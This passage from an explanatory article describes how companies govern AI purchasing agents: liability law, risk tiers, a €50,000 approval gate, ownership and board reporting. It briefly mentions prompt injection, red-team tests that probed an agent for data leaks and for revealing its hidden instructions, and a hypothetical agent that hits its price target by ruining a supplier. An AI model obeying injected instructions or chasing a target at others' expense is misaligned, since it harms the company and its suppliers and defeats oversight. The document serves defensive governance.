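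The EU regulation DORA gives the management bodies of banks and other financial companies "ultimate responsibility" for managing technology risk, as Advisera's *Article 5* puts it. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* calls DORA a deep change, though it acknowledges that boards already had some responsibility for this risk.

### What the company owes to others

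A customer who loses money because of an agent will usually claim against the company, whatever its directors knew. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company would be unwise to assume they will rule differently when it designs an agent.

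Nannini and colleagues include the EU's revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that apply to agents alongside the AI Act. The directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data without proving that anyone was negligent. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, so the directive doesn't cover the unneeded seals. But if the agent orders a cheaper seal that can't withstand hot water, and the manufacturer fits it to a household pump that then floods a cellar, the householder can claim against the manufacturer, whether a human buyer or an agent chose the seal.

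| Source of liability | Who claims against whom | What the claim turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Caremark duty | Shareholders, on the company's behalf, against directors or officers | Bad faith |
| NIS2, Article 20 | Depends on national law, against members of the management body | The organisation's breach of its cybersecurity duties |
| *Moffatt* | A customer against the company | Careless information that the customer relied on |
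| Product Liability Directive | An injured person against the manufacturer | A defect that caused the harm |

A hard rule that lets the agent order only part numbers the engineering department has approved would help prevent the flooded cellar, but a spending limit would still let the agent buy the cheaper seal. The lawyers and engineers therefore need to look at every kind of harm the agent could cause before the board discusses limits.

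### From an inventory to a risk limit

Nannini and colleagues say a provider's basic compliance task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The company may first have to find its agents. *From AI autonomy to accountable action*, Deloitte's 2026 advice for heads of legal departments, reports that many legal teams are surprised by how many agents exist. The manufacturer should compile its inventory from both the agent's accounts and the design documents, because a permission that a developer added for a test and forgot will appear only in the account.

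The next step is to rank the actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. An agent's access to sensitive data and the difficulty of reversing its actions increase the impact, while autonomy, complex tasks and exposure to outside systems make failure more likely. For the purchasing agent, the ranking might be:

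| Action | Possible harm | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare quotes | A poor choice of supplier | Yes, before ordering | Automatic |
| Order up to €50,000 from an approved supplier | Wasted money | Until five o'clock | Automatic, with later review |
| Send a standard confirmation | Confusion about an order | No | Automatic, with fixed text and address |
| Order above €50,000 | A large loss | Seldom, once production starts | A manager approves |
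| Order from a new supplier | Fraud or a breach of sanctions | Seldom, once the company has paid | The purchasing department reviews |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Payments to a thief | Seldom | The agent has no access |

The company should consider harm and reversibility together. Nobody can recall the confirmation email, for example, but it can do little damage because it is a fixed message about an existing order.

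IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore company that sells business automation, scored each type of internal IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into a tier that the agent handles alone, with audits every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

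Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, but that depends on what the access exposes. An administrator can revoke permission to open a salary file, but the user may already have read it. In this tier, the user who made the request also confirms the agent's proposed action, so confirmation alone wouldn't stop someone from requesting and confirming access they shouldn't have.

The board doesn't need to rule on each row of such a table. It can decide how much the company is prepared to lose, and staff can calculate the settings from that. Suppose the board decides that the agent must not be able to waste more than €400,000 before anyone examines its orders properly, and that buyers examine each week's orders by the end of the following week. An agent that goes wrong on a Monday could spend two weeks' allowance before they finish, so:

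weekly cap = €400,000 / 2 = €200,000

This is the purchasing account's cap on total weekly spending, described earlier. If the examination took nine weeks instead of one, ten weeks' orders would be at risk and the cap would have to fall to €40,000. A company with slow audits therefore has to tighten permissions or pay for faster audits. The calculation leaves out orders above €50,000, because those need a manager's approval and go through the manager's account.

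### One board decision becomes one rule

Suppose the board also adopts this resolution: "No AI agent may commit the company to more than €50,000 unless a person with authority for that amount approves."

Most companies already have a delegation of authority, a document that states who may spend how much. It usually lists job titles, so the manufacturer adds a line for the agent:

| Who | May commit the company to |
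|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | €50,000, with approved suppliers only |
| Production manager | €50,000 |
| Purchasing manager | €250,000 |
| Finance director | €1 million |

IMDA advises against letting users give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A production manager therefore can't raise the agent's limit to €80,000 to get an urgent order through.

The lawyers then have to define "commit". It clearly includes placing a new order, and it should also include increasing an existing one, since an agent could otherwise place an order for €45,000 and raise it to €60,000 the next day. Accepting a quote by email can also create a contract, which is one reason the agent has no free-text email. In many legal systems, a supplier that reasonably believes an order is authorised can hold the company to it, even if the order exceeds an internal limit. The check therefore has to run before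 the order leaves the company.

An engineer can now write the condition:

value(order after the action, in euros) > 50,000 ∧ no valid approval → hold

An approval is valid only if it covers this supplier, amount and version of the order, and comes from someone whose own limit is high enough. The lawyer and the engineer can check that they mean the same thing by agreeing on test cases before anyone writes the code:

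| Test case | Expected result |
|---|---|
| New order for exactly €50,000 | Goes ahead |
| New order for £45,000, at €1.15 to the pound | Held, because it is worth €51,750 |
| Existing order raised from €45,000 to €60,000 | Held |
| €62,000 order approved by the production manager | Still held |
| €62,000 order approved by the purchasing manager, then raised to €68,000 | Held again |
| Two €31,000 orders to one supplier in a week | The purchasing account rejects the second, because it allows only €50,000 a week with each supplier |

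The gate allows both orders in the last case, so the account's limit for each supplier has to catch the second. The policy file lists the board resolution as the rule's source. If the board later lowers the figure to €30,000, a search for that resolution will find every setting that depends on it.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a similar chain in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director signs a digital credential that sets the payroll agent's permissions for that month. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the expense limits and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. A ceiling on the total wouldn't reveal that two employees had received each other's salaries, so the company still needs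 checks on individual payments.

### What lawyers settle before building starts

Deloitte wants lawyers on the project team from the start, because a review at the end may find problems that only a redesign can fix. It asks them to help decide what the agent may do, where a person must approve its actions, who owns the business process and when to escalate a problem.

For the purchasing agent, the lawyers would also have to read the suppliers' terms. If placing an order accepts a supplier's standard conditions, the agent might agree to an unlimited liability clause on an order well under €50,000. The company could have a lawyer approve each supplier's terms once and have the gate block orders if the terms change. The lawyers should also review the contract with the agent's vendor. IMDA suggests checking its terms on security, performance and data protection, and limiting the agent's use if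 they are inadequate.

Legal, security and product teams won't always agree. Deloitte advises lawyers to work through disagreement "without defaulting to control", and IMDA suggests which team should do what, but neither names a person to break a deadlock. A company has to decide this for itself. The distinction in the Boeing ruling between legal duties and business risk offers a starting point:

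- If the lawyers conclude that an action would break the law, the agent may not take it, and no manager can overrule them for commercial reasons.
- If a control that the board requires fails its test, the head of security can stop the launch.
- Within the law and the board's limits, the owner of the business process decides.
- If the law is unclear or the teams can't agree, an executive chosen by the board decides in writing. Only the board can change its own limits.

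Suppose the product team wants the agent to negotiate with suppliers by email and expects to save 3%, or €300,000 a year on purchases of €10 million. The lawyers fear that the agent will make promises by accident, and the security team fears prompt injection. Negotiating by email isn't illegal, so the lawyers have no veto, and the decision goes to the executive. As a compromise, the agent could draft each email and a buyer could send it. The company might keep most of the saving, although the buyers' time would offset some of it.

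### Owner, launch and reports

An agent needs an owner before it goes live. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an April 2026 article on the World Economic Forum's website, Sharma writes that "a named executive must own the consequence" of what an agent does. That executive also needs the authority to suspend the agent, pay for repairs and refuse to expand its duties, or they become another "liability sponge".

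According to IMDA, PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent that drafts internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for whether the agent is appropriate and properly supervised. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agent, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The manufacturer could make its head of purchasing the owner and have the finance department, which doesn't benefit from faster orders, check the results.

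Testing should include attempts to break the limits. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether its internal agent revealed data to the wrong employees. Knovel used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. For instance, a tester might log in as a user who could see only property data and ask increasingly indirect questions about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those an authorised user received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. IMDA's summary describes these methods but not how often data leaked.

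After the tests, somebody has to accept the remaining risk, and the owner can do so within the board's limits. A gradual launch makes this decision less uncertain. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It used this phase to fix problems and build central logging before it began extending access to other agencies.

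Once the agent is running, its owner has to report exceptions. A useful page for the manufacturer's board would give the number of orders held, refused and timed out, as well as any order that the purchasing system accepted without a matching trace. It would also list faults still open from the last report and changes to the agent's limits. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override the agent. If managers refuse only two of 400 orders but catch nine of ten planted errors, the low rate probably means the agent makes few mistakes, not that managers approve everything.

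In the Boeing shareholders' case, the court agreed with the company that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". That helped the directors, but when reports mention every risk, a board can miss the one that matters. The manufacturer could send the board routine figures every quarter and tell the chair within a day if an order bypasses the gate. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, draw a similar lesson and recommend clear escalation channels and records of follow-up made at the time. Their law firm represented Boeing, so they know what helps directors in court, but that may not be what prevents accidents.

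### What the advice agrees on, and where it differs

IMDA, Deloitte and Sharma all say that the organisation remains responsible for its agents and that people should approve some high-stakes actions. IMDA gives the most technical detail. It prefers fixed limits built into the system over instructions in a prompt, but accepts model-based checks for risks that are hard to define, such as harmful content. Deloitte concentrates on the lawyers' role and says little about how to enforce their decisions.

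Sharma is more radical, telling boards to "audit the reward, not the route", meaning that they should examine what an agent tries to achieve instead of its individual decisions. He imagines a purchasing agent that negotiates so hard for lower prices that it ruins a supplier the company depends on. The agent breaks no rule and meets its target. The manufacturer's controls have this gap because they don't cover what happens to suppliers. The board could set a second target, such as keeping at least two suppliers for every critical part, and have the gate enforce it.

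But a company can't judge an agent by its goal alone, because an agent told to buy good seals at a fair price can still follow an injected instruction. Sharma also proposes a "synthetic subpoena" drill, in which managers defend one of the agent's decisions as if in court and trace it back to human intentions. To do that, they need a record of the steps the agent took. His claim that fast systems "cannot be audited retroactively" is too strong as well, since an auditor can check last month's orders however quickly the agent placed them, though it's too late to prevent them.

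IMDA's framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The version published in May 2026 reflects feedback from more than 60 companies. That is consultation, not a survey, and it can't show what share of companies use these controls. The framework's case studies show what particular companies say they do:

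| Organisation | Practice | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Dayos | Three risk tiers for IT requests | Replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licences |
| MSD, a drug maker with 75,000 employees | Five levels of agency, with stricter review at each stage | Still installing the software that will enforce rules on the highest levels |
| OCBC's private bank | Agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and people decide | No figures |
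| GovTech | Coding agents introduced in phases | Found and fixed network and usability problems |
| Terminal 3 | Signed limits for each payroll run | No figures |

The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and Dayos and Terminal 3 sell related technology. None of the five companies reports how many errors its agents made before and after it introduced the controls. Dayos's savings come from spending less on licences and are not evidence that its tiers prevent harm.

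Not all the cases follow the framework's advice. IMDA recommends giving agents only the access they need, yet its cases include Stability Solutions, whose 26 internal agents run on a system designed to have access to as much information as possible. The company is stricter with the agent that talks to outsiders, and has employees read incoming messages before the agent sees them. Advice from IMDA, Deloitte and Sharma is therefore good evidence of what careful organisations now consider sensible, but much weaker evidence of what works.

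### Control on paper

A board may approve a €50,000 rule and read every quarter that no agent has broken it, but that report covers only the agents and routes that someone has connected to the gate. It would miss, for example, an agent that a sales employee set up to order samples with a company credit card. The report may also come from the team that built the gate, which has little reason to look for failures. On this view, technical rules can make matters worse, because a precise figure may convince directors that they control the company's agents and discourage them from asking further questions. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) add in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that it is often hard to tell why an AI system behaves as it does, which makes it harder for a company to monitor.

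The objection is a good reason not to rely on the quarterly figure alone, but a weaker argument against the rule itself, which still stops the purchasing agent's unapproved orders. The board can ask for evidence that doesn't come from the agent's developers. Internal auditors can compare all supplier invoices with the trace and look for unregistered agents, as Sharma recommends. An outside tester can try to place a forbidden order through every tool the agent has. Both should be able to report to the board without going through the agent's owner.

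Outside testing has limits too. City Developments prioritized data leakage in its test, so a good result would not have shown whether its agent could be tricked into sending a payment. The company being tested also usually pays the tester. The board should therefore approve the scope and ask what the tester left out.

Boeing's case shows that even accurate reports may not be enough. After the door plug came off, the US aviation regulator audited the company and alleged 97 cases of non-compliance. Management's reports had told the board about manufacturing problems, including the wrongly certified steps, for years, but they triggered no automatic consequence. The board of the manufacturer using the agent could decide in advance that if the same serious fault appears in two quarterly reports in a row, the agent's limit falls from €50,000 to €5,000 until an auditor confirms the repair. Software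 can apply that reduction on the day of the second report, even if management is still working on the problem.
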